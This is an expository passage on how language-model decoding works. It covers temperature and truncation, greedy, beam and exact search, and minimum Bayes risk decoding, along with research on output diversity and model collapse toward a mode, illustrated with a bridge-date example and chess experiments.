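The bridge model's 60/40 split appears only across many samples at temperature 1, since each sample gives a single year and no sign that the authors disagreed. Measuring the split well takes a lot of samples. Even with 50, the number that Nakkiran and colleagues used for each question, 1932 could easily come up anywhere from 23 to 37 times.

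### Temperature and truncation

Sampling software often changes the probabilities before it draws a token. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the new total:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds between two dates to the power 1/*T*. The odds of 1932 start at 1.5 to 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become 2.25 to 1, which turns the 60/40 split into about 69/31. At *T* = 0.1 they rise to about 58 to 1, or 98/2, so sampling at a low temperature can look like a majority vote. At *T* = 2 the split flattens to 55/45. Temperature never changes which date is more probable and never rules out a date completely.

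Truncation does rule out dates. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*. The table shows how often each method produces 1934, first for the usual split and then for a corpus in which only eight of the 100 authors write 1934.

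| Method | 40 authors write 1934 | 8 authors write 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 1.7% | practically never |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 40% | never |
| Top-k, *k* = 1 | never | never |

In the second corpus, 1932 has a probability of 0.92, which is enough to fill the nucleus. What the other eight authors wrote then never appears in the output, however many times someone asks. Top-k sampling particularly affects minority answers that are scattered. If sixty authors write 1932 and the other forty each give a different year, keeping only the ten most likely tokens removes 31 of those years and raises the probability of 1932 from 0.6 to 0.87.

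Samplers truncate the distribution because a model gives a little probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense. If these add up to 0.5 per cent at every step, a text of 200 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. But truncation depends only on probability, so it removes rare opinions along with typing errors.

### Comparisons with what people write

At temperature 1 and without truncation, the output has exactly the spread of the model's own distribution. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) tested whether people show the same spread, one word at a time. It used data from an earlier project, which had cut off 55 English passages from news, fiction and science after every word and asked about 40 people to guess the next word of each of the 2,687 resulting openings. The paper compared these guesses with words sampled from two base models, GPT-2 and the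 much larger BLOOM, and from the post-trained ChatGPT of the time.

The first column of figures below gives the average distance between two distributions, on the same measure Izzo used. The second compares each model's confidence in its top word with how often the passage's author used that word. In both columns, 0 is perfect.

| Source of the words | Distance from people's guesses | Calibration error for the author's word |
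|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate answers | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT, one list of 40 words | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Two groups of about 20 people differ a lot by chance alone, so the fair baseline for GPT-2's distance from people is 0.42, not zero. Even against that baseline, Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before its distances looked like those between people. GPT-2 did well where the opening allowed few next words, as in the middle of a fixed phrase, and badly where it allowed many.

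Ilia and Aziz treat the second column mainly as proof that this kind of calibration error is a misleading measure. It can also be read more favorably for base models, since GPT-2 learned from finished text and its confidence at temperature 1 matched that text almost perfectly. Volunteers guessing one word at a time don't know where the sentence is going, as an author does, so part of the gap between GPT-2 and their guesses may reflect the difference between guessing and writing. However, the second column covers only the top word, and all these models are several years old.

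The distances also don't show whether the models varied too much or too little. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured this for whole texts in *What Comes Next?*. They used four tasks for which several people had responded to the same input, drew up to ten samples per input from a model suited to each task, and measured how much the samples differed from each other in wording, grammar and meaning. They then measured the differences among the human texts in the same way.

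The model's samples varied less than people's writing when the task was translating or simplifying sentences. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten samples used the same phrase. In stories and conversation, the samples varied somewhat more than people's writing. When one speaker in a dialogue had to take a business call, the people all wrote short replies such as "Sure! Go ahead." Most of the model's replies were long statements, including "You don't need a business call. You need a friend."

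Sampling from the unaltered distribution matched human variety best in every task except conversation, although most truncation settings did nearly as well. The models were small and trained for particular tasks, and the translation model's training included a technique known to distort its samples. The results are still evidence against a general rule that sampled text is more uniform, or more varied, than human text.

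### Base models and post-trained models

The direction is more consistent when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained versions. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. By a standard measure, the answers from four post-trained versions were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, because those versions kept answering 7. Meta's post-trained version gave 7 most of the time.

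The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. People asked for a random number favor 7 too, so a model that reproduced human text faithfully should not spread its answers evenly. On this reading, the base model learned this preference from human text and post-training strengthened it.

One result seems to contradict this. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, three of the four post-trained models with 70 billion parameters came closer to an even spread than the base model, because they avoided repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, which happens in only about one in 650 random sequences of this kind. The base model's sequences most often had three, as random sequences do.

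Creative writing shows the same loss. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, from 0 to 100 per cent. A base model with 70 billion parameters scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after training on example responses, and to 10.8 per cent after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one example, three sampled stories that opened with "Without a goodbye" all had a woman named Elara vanish and leave her side of the bed cold. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes post-training as concentrating probability early in the output. If nearly every story introduces Elara in its first sentence, later choices can't add much variety.

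Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame the people who rate answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a base model. If a model trains on such ratings, and several answers are otherwise equally good, the best it can do is:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

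Here *α* is how strongly raters prefer typical answers, and *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. The formula has the same form as temperature sampling, with *T* = 1/*γ*. If *α* equals *β* and raters cannot tell which date is right, the bridge model's 60/40 split becomes 69/31, as it does at *T* = 0.5.

This can only be part of the explanation, because in the poem experiment the largest drop came before the model had trained on any preferences. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar pattern. They stated a target in the prompt, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and asked for one draw at a time, 200 times for each of five targets. They measured the distance between the answers and the target as Ilia and Aziz did.

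The base versions of three small models had average distances from the targets of 0.19 to 0.20, and the post-trained versions had 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. The post-trained Mistral model had trained only on example responses, without ratings. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the distance grew at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. Further pretraining did not increase the distance in Qwen2.5. A version pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, was slightly closer to the targets than the original base model.

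The base models were poor samplers too, and failed on both of the harder targets with five options. Following an instruction to draw at random is a different skill from reproducing the shares in a corpus, so these distances measure the effect of post-training better than they measure a base model's fidelity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and reports that the same sequence of training methods reduced variety by different amounts when the training data differed.

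### How similar is too similar

The best-known claim about uniform output, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret because the sampling method excluded the rarest continuations. The study drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. It converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8.

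Responses to the same request share a subject and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody had collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unknown how much more uniform the models are than people.

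Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described the responses as forming two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river and 13.6 per cent to a weaver, but there were also many other comparisons, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In the original study's responses, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river. Much of the variety in the new responses came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once, so someone who asked a typical model for one metaphor would see less variety than these results suggest.

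### Drawing an answer and describing the spread

Asking the model what share of writers say 1932 could also show how far authors disagree, but it is a different task from repeatedly sampling a date. When the model gives a percentage, it continues text by people who discuss how opinions divide, rather than by people who state the date. None of the 100 bridge authors wrote about that division, so a base model trained only on their sentences would learn the 60/40 split but have no examples of how to report it.

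Post-trained models often have the opposite problem. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 70/30 target, it answered A in all 200 draws, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30 per cent. Raising the temperature could not have fixed the draws. For some targets, the natural logarithm of the odds between the top two answers was above 14. Recovering a 70/30 split from that would take a temperature of about 17, and the software allowed at most 2.

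The prompt had stated the target, so the model may have done little more than copy it. A stronger test used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, using a prompt that described each person's age, income, party and other traits. In the other, it estimated the distribution of answers directly. The average distance from the real results was 0.46 for the sampled answers and 0.22 for the direct estimates. Using the traits of actual respondents did not bring the sampled answers closer to the real results. In a smaller check that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the combinations.

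Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, so sampling could recover some of the missing spread. The direct estimates may also have done better partly because GPT-4o had learned some of Pew's published percentages from articles about the surveys. In that case, the estimates would repeat poll results and be little evidence of the balance of opinions in the corpus.

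Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, and averaged the results of ten trials. The averaged probabilities were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12. When they asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas. A model could also produce similar probabilities by giving more weight to large and famous states, so the match does not prove that it has access to the frequencies.

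Asking for several answers with their probabilities also restored some variety in the poem experiment, to about 30 per cent after every stage of post-training, compared with 45.4 per cent for the base model. The improvement may not come from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on simple questions with many correct answers, this method did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the correct answers, and the version with probabilities covered 87.2 per cent.

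## Which answer greedy and beam search pick

Someone who asks when the bridge opened usually wants one date, not a hundred samples or a list of percentages. The model's most likely answer seems a natural one to give, but which answer that is can depend on whether we compare the probabilities of next tokens, whole strings or meanings.

### Tokens, strings and meanings

The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, each two tokens long: "A B" with probability 0.40, "C D" with 0.35 and "C E" with 0.25. "C D" and "C E" mean the same thing, and "A B" contradicts them.

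Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. The first token is A with probability 0.40 and C with probability 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so it picks C. After C, D has probability 0.35/0.60 ≈ 0.58 and E has 0.42, so the output is "C D". An exact search compares whole strings and returns "A B".

| What the method compares | Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
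| Next tokens (greedy decoding) | C D | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Whole strings (exact search) | A B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Meanings | C D or C E | 0.35 or 0.25 | 0.60 |

Exact search returns the minority answer. Greedy decoding returns the majority answer, but only because both wordings of that answer start with C. If the second wording were "F E", the first token would be A, C or F with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and greedy decoding would also return "A B". Lowering the temperature has the same weakness because it acts on one token at a time, so it moves samples towards the greedy answer rather than the most probable string.

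*Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that greedy decoding never goes back to change a token. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step. It extends each one by every possible token, then keeps only the most probable results. With a beam width of 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and C after the first step and finds "A B" at the second.

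According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), beam search consistently finds more probable strings than greedy decoding, but it can still miss the most probable one. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that no fast method can find the most probable string for every distribution. In the worst case, where all strings are almost equally probable, a method has to check essentially all of them. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁹⁴ strings.

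The three modes coincide when the answer is a single token. After "The bridge opened in", 1932 is the most probable token, the most probable string and the most probable meaning. The modes can differ when people can phrase an answer in several ways, which is true of almost any answer longer than a word or two.

### Joining one author's opening to another's ending

Suppose the probabilities represent 100 authors, of whom 40 write "A B", 35 write "C D" and 25 write "C E". Greedy decoding picks C because 60 authors start with it, and then picks D because more of those 60 continue with D than with E. The 25 who wrote "C E" therefore help select C, but the output is "C D", which none of them wrote.

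The mismatch can be worse when authors vary what they write. Suppose each opening phrase is one token, and engineers and travel writers each write half of the texts about the bridge. Engineers write "Records show 1932" 80 per cent of the time and "Locals say 1934" the other 20 per cent. Travel writers start with "Locals say" 90 per cent of the time, followed by a year from 1920 to 1929, each equally often.

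Over all the texts, "Locals say" has a probability of 0.55 and "Records show" has 0.40, so greedy decoding starts with "Locals say". After that opening, 1934 has a probability of 0.10/0.55, or 18 per cent, and each year in the 1920s has about 8 per cent, so greedy decoding picks 1934. The resulting answer, "Locals say 1934", combines the travel writers' most common opening with a year that only engineers give, and engineers write this sentence only one time in five. Its overall probability is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for "Records show 1932".

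Under greedy decoding, a model that matched its corpus exactly would produce only strings that appear in the corpus, because each step picks a token that some author has put after all the previous ones. Real models can also produce strings that nobody has written. Miao and Kearns's bigram models, for instance, mixed up the details of different films.

Which answer is best also depends on the goal of decoding. Trauger and Tewari consider the goal of getting as many individual tokens right as possible. In the first example, C is the most likely token in the first position, and B, with probability 0.40, is the most likely in the second. The best answer by this standard is therefore "C B", a sequence with probability zero.

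Exact search doesn't splice authors in this way, but it favours claims that people always word the same way. If a share *m* of authors make a claim and are split evenly among *k* wordings, each wording has a probability of only *m*/*k*. Suppose sixty authors give 1932 in two different sentences, thirty each, and forty copy one sentence that gives 1934. The most probable string then gives 1934. Even a 90 per cent majority split evenly among ten wordings loses to a 10 per cent minority with a single wording, because 0.90/10 is 0.09. Long answers are also at a disadvantage, because each extra word gives authors another chance to differ.

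### What exact search found in translation models

The clearest measurements of these differences come from machine translation. The translation models discussed here also predict one token at a time and minimise the same loss as language models, but they condition on a source sentence. Most sentences have many good translations, so a model can spread its probability over many strings.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most probable translation. Their program starts with the translation from beam search, then explores alternatives. Adding a token to a string can only lower its probability, so the program abandons a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far.

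They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences, using a model that translates into German. BLEU, in the table below, is a score out of 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable string | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
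| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was the empty string. Beam search gave good translations only because it usually missed the most probable one. Even with a beam of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6 per cent of sentences. Longer sentences were more likely to have the empty string as their most probable translation, and nearly all those over 40 tokens did.

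An empty translation can be more probable than every good one because it consists of a single token, the one that marks the end. If the most probable good translation has 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its total probability is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. The empty translation is more probable than that if the model gives the end marker a probability of one in 2,000 at the very start.

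*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) examined the rest of the distribution, using models trained to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The study sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from the models' unaltered distributions and compared them with human translations on length, word frequencies, and ordered pairs of words. In most cases the samples were reasonably close to the human translations. Beam search translations differed more, usually by being shorter, and their words and word pairs matched the training data least.

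The samples also show that any single translation has little probability. For sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together covered 16.4 to 57.8 per cent of the probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9 to 9.1 per cent for German and under 1 per cent for Nepali and Sinhala. For 87.3 per cent of the Sinhala-to-English test sentences, no two samples were the same.

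The beam search translation was often missing from the samples too. It appeared at least once for just under half of the German test sentences, and for 4.8 to 8.4 per cent of those in the other two languages. Samples were rarely empty, and even sentences with at least one empty sample averaged only 1.2 per 1,000.

Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation is essentially arbitrary and is poor evidence of how well a model has learned its corpus. This is a strong reason to use samples instead of greedy or beam search to find out what a corpus contains, but a weaker reason to use a single sample as a translation. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets and beam search averaged 28.6.

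### Why the most probable string can be bad

Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model. In their view it fails to register whether a translation conveys the content of the source, and it has a built-in bias towards short output. They repeated the exact search with a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence, and many translations were still much too short. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length corrected the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 on BLEU, slightly below ordinary beam search at 37.0. (These scores come from the roughly half of the sentences for which the search was feasible.)

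Eikema and Aziz put much of the blame on the decision to look for the mode. If thousands of translations have similar, tiny probabilities, the most probable one may be no better in any other way. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes a comparison with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The single most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Results with about ten tails are typical because there are trillions of them, although each one is far less probable than 100 heads. Similarly, text produced by choosing the most predictable word every time is unlike what people write, and it often becomes dull or repetitive.

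The coin shows that a mode can be unusual without any fault in the model. It does not explain why the mode should be empty, since a string of heads is at least made of ordinary tosses. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, fill this gap by adding a small amount of bad text to the corpus. Suppose there are *N* equally common good answers and *K* equally common bad ones, and a fraction *ε* of the corpus is bad. Each good answer has a probability of (1 − *ε*)/*N* and each bad one has *ε*/*K*, so the most probable string is bad whenever:

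$$\varepsilon > \frac{K}{N+K}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and ten bad ones, more than a third of the corpus would have to be bad for the mode to be bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, and then a bad fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. A model that had learned such a corpus perfectly would still have a bad mode, although someone who sampled from it would practically never see a bad abstract.

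Error messages and cookie notices recur word for word on the web, while two people almost never write the same essay. The most common complete page is therefore more likely to be an error message than an essay, even though no reader would take it as the consensus of the web's authors.

Yoshida and colleagues' tests of an existing Chinese-to-English translation model support this explanation. The model correctly gave an empty translation a lower probability as source sentences got longer, but the probability of each good translation fell faster. The table shows how close the probabilities of competing translations can be. It gives the most probable translation of each length for one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand.

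| Length in tokens | Translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (none) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 1 in 18,000 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

Each of the five translations is less probable than the empty string, but all five mean that four people died, and together they have about three quarters of the empty string's probability. Including only a few more translations with the same meaning would raise the total above the empty string's probability.

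The table also illustrates Yoshida and colleagues' main finding, that the most probable string of a given length is nearly always fluent if that length is sufficient. This is consistent with the short translations that Stahlberg and Byrne still found after setting a minimum length, because a minimum still allows strings of different lengths, and the search still favors shorter ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on BLEU, better than beam search. Yoshida and colleagues could run exact searches only up to 12 tokens, so their finding is less certain for longer texts.

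Both the model and the search seem to contribute to the problem. When a distribution is flat, a tiny fault can determine its mode, but there has to be a fault, either in the corpus or in what the model learned from it. Better models have fewer of these faults. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger and more carefully tuned model gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 per cent of sentences, half the rate of the standard model.

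Searching for the mode can also help avoid errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a corpus in which writers misspell one word in ten at random. A 100-word sample from a perfect model would contain about ten misspellings, but the most probable text would contain none, because each word's correct spelling is more common than any one misspelling. Exact search therefore avoids common errors that are all different, which sampling reproduces, but it can return a rare error that is always the same.

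### Results for language models

Yoshida and colleagues applied the exact search to LLaMA-7B, a base language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 human-written instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of them. For two post-trained versions of the model, Alpaca and Guanaco, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent. One would expect these lower rates, because the examples used in their further training always included a full response, whereas a base model may be continuing a document that stops after the instruction.

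Most of the instructions for which the base model's mode was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer, so the probability was spread over fewer wordings. Some non-empty modes had other faults. The base model's mode often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 of the instructions.

The researchers then tried to exclude bad responses by guiding beam search with a classifier. They trained it to predict, from the start of a response, whether a separate scoring model would rate the finished text as good. On 248 instructions, human judges preferred the guided responses 55.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5 per cent. The base model could evidently give probable answers that were also good, but the classifier was trained on quality, so it did more than remove empty and repetitive text.

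*Reflection-Window Decoding* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied post-trained models newer than LLaMA-7B, with up to 14 billion parameters, and used beam search as a stand-in for exact search. Greedy decoding often produced less probable text than beam search did, even within a small number of tokens.

They also prove that when a greedy text first becomes less probable than the most probable text of the same length, its latest token must have had a probability below a certain limit. In the A-to-E example, the limit is the probability of "A B" divided by that of C, or 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, and D's probability of 0.58 is below it. A low probability is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that greedy decoding has gone wrong, because there may be several good ways to continue.

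More probable texts were not reliably better. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium scored 78.1 per cent with greedy decoding and 76.4 per cent with beam search. The difference came mostly from humanities questions, where greedy decoding scored 71.9 per cent and beam search 68.7 per cent. Beam search was slightly ahead on science and mathematics. When GPT-4o judged conversations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beam search had a win rate of 46.3 per cent against greedy decoding. These models are post-trained, so the results are better evidence about chat assistants than about how a base model reflects its corpus.

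### Choosing by meaning

Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) replaces the most probable string with the one most similar, on average, to everything else the model might write. In the version that Eikema and Aziz use, the software draws *S* samples *y*₁ to *y*ₛ, treats each different sample as a candidate *h*, and picks the candidate with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

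The result depends heavily on the function *u*, which measures the similarity between two texts. The next table shows the average scores for the A-to-E example with three choices of *u*. Each gives 1 for identical strings and 0 for strings with different meanings. They differ only in the score they give to different strings with the same meaning.

| Candidate | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
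|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C D | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| C E | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.60 |

MBR picks the most probable string when rewordings earn no credit, as Eikema and Aziz note, and the most probable meaning when they earn full credit. "C D" already overtakes "A B" once a rewording earns more than 0.2, because 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40, the score of "A B".

MBR seldom picks an empty translation, because it resembles none of the other samples. With 30 samples per sentence, MBR averaged 28.8 on METEOR over Eikema and Aziz's test sets, about the same as beam search at 28.6. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and worse for German (34.4 against 37.1). Picking the sample closest to the human translation would have given 32.0, so the samples contained better translations than either method produced. MBR also used METEOR to measure similarity between samples,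 which may have given it a slight advantage.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested where MBR helps. When about 10 per cent of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source sentence, beam search produced copies about half the time and MBR less than 10 per cent of the time. MBR also produced fewer fluent translations unrelated to the source. But its translations reflected the faults of the similarity measure it used. For example, translations from Danish into Esperanto averaged between 10.6 and 12.5 tokens depending on the measure, compared with 11.9 for human translations. MBR also overused common words, though less than beam search did.

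These similarity measures compare wording, so MBR can pick a fact that most samples contradict. Suppose 40 samples are "The bridge opened in 1934", 30 are "The bridge opened in 1932" and 30 are "Nineteen thirty-two". If *u* is the share of words in common, the first two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, since they share four of their five words, and the third shares no words with either. The first sentence scores 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.64, and the second scores 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.62. MBR picks 1934, although 60 of the 100 samples give 1932.

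Grouping the samples by meaning before counting them avoids this. Nakkiran and colleagues used this grouping to measure confidence, and it is also the usual way to combine several chains of thought that end in a number. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes such "majority voting" as MBR with exact matching, applied after software has put the answers into a standard form. It interprets the consensus results for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 in the same way. All the votes come from one model, so calling the method "voting" doesn't show that the majority answer is likely to be right.

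If a model matches its corpus, the largest group of samples will usually give the claim that appears most often there, however many wordings it has. A less common claim can win when the split is close. With 30 samples from the 60/40 bridge model, 1934, the less common date, would appear more often than the other date about one time in ten, and the two would tie about one time in thirteen.

Long answers are harder to group, because two essays seldom agree on every point. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that MBR on raw text can then only return one of the samples. It proposes converting the samples into a structure suited to the task and finding the best answer in that form, which may differ from every sample. Someone still has to decide which differences between answers matter. For a visitor who wants to know roughly how old the bridge is, 1932 and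 1934 are the same answer, and the model's probability for "the early 1930s" is 1.

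## When the most likely answer is better than the authors'

A model that always gives its most probable answer can be right more often than anyone who wrote its corpus. For example, the chess model mentioned at the start outplayed the people it had learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues also work out when this is possible. They give each answer a reward, such as 1 for the correct date and 0 for any other, and compare the model's average reward with that of the best author in its corpus.

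### Why imitation alone is not enough

Suppose that *k* authors are equally likely to answer every question, and that a model matches their average distribution exactly. If author *i* earns an average reward of *R*ᵢ, then a model that samples at temperature 1 earns:

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so this model never does better than its best author. In the next table, three authors are unsure when a bridge opened. The correct year is 1932.

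| Author | 1932 | 1930 | 1934 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Emil | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Fay | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 17% | 20% | 23% |

Sampling from the average gives the correct year 40 per cent of the time, which is less often than Dora does. Greedy decoding gives it every time. The correct year is the most likely answer, even with less than half of the probability, because each author makes a different mistake. Partial sharpening also helps, since a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of 1932 to 57 per cent.

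Zhang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding beats the best author if and only if sampling does so at every sufficiently low temperature. Whether greedy decoding beats the best author depends on how the authors' errors are distributed.

Their proofs define temperature by replacing each probability *p* with exp(*p*/*τ*) and rescaling, whereas sampling software raises *p* to the power 1/*τ* and rescales. With only two possible years, their version turns a 60/40 split into 55/45 at *τ* = 1, where ordinary temperature leaves it unchanged. Both versions approach greedy decoding as *τ* falls to zero, so the proofs hold for either, but values of *τ* are not comparable between them.

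The effect can occur with a single author. A writer might know the correct year but, one time in five, pick at random from ten possible years, including the correct one. She would write the correct year 82 per cent of the time and each wrong year 2 per cent of the time. A model that learns these shares and decodes greedily would always give the correct year. It would still do so if she picked at random nine times in ten, because the correct year would have 19 per cent and each wrong year 9 per cent. Here, the majority vote that Zhang and colleagues describe is taken over one writer's answers.

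They also consider specialists. Suppose there are 100 bridges and 100 authors, and each author knows the date of a different bridge and guesses at random among ten years for the rest. For any bridge, the average of their distributions gives the correct year a probability of 10.9 per cent and each wrong year 9.9 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore gets all 100 dates right, while each author gets about 11 right.

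This result is fragile. If just two of the 99 guessers believe the same wrong year is correct, that year gets 11.7 per cent, the correct one gets 10.7 per cent, and greedy decoding gives the wrong year. Even without that shared error, a real model might fail to learn the correct year's small lead, since ignoring it would raise the loss by only 0.0004 nats.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and another on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

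Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The researchers had rated the Stockfish levels by playing them against other chess programs, so the models' ratings depend on a chain of comparisons between programs, while the players' ratings come from games against people. The stated margins of error can't explain a gain of nearly 500 points, but the 200-point gain by the model trained on players rated up to 1300 is less certain.

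To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the weakest of the three models. For each move it made at a temperature of 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent. Most of the increase came from large improvements in a small number of positions. The model also picked the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

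Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on players up to 1500 failed because its data were less varied. They measured variety in positions that had occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games:

$$\text{variety} = \frac{-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)}{\log_2(\text{number of legal moves})}$$

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of players who chose move *m*. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. On average, the measure was highest for players rated up to 1000 and lowest for players rated up to 1500. The researchers interpret this to mean that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors.

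This is plausible but not well tested. There are only three data sets, and most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure mostly covers openings and endgames. The measure also counts a choice between two good moves as variety, although such variety leaves no errors to remove. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing from the list of moves alone, cannot play much above a rating of 1500 whatever it learns from. Two models with different training data reached about the same rating, which fits this explanation.

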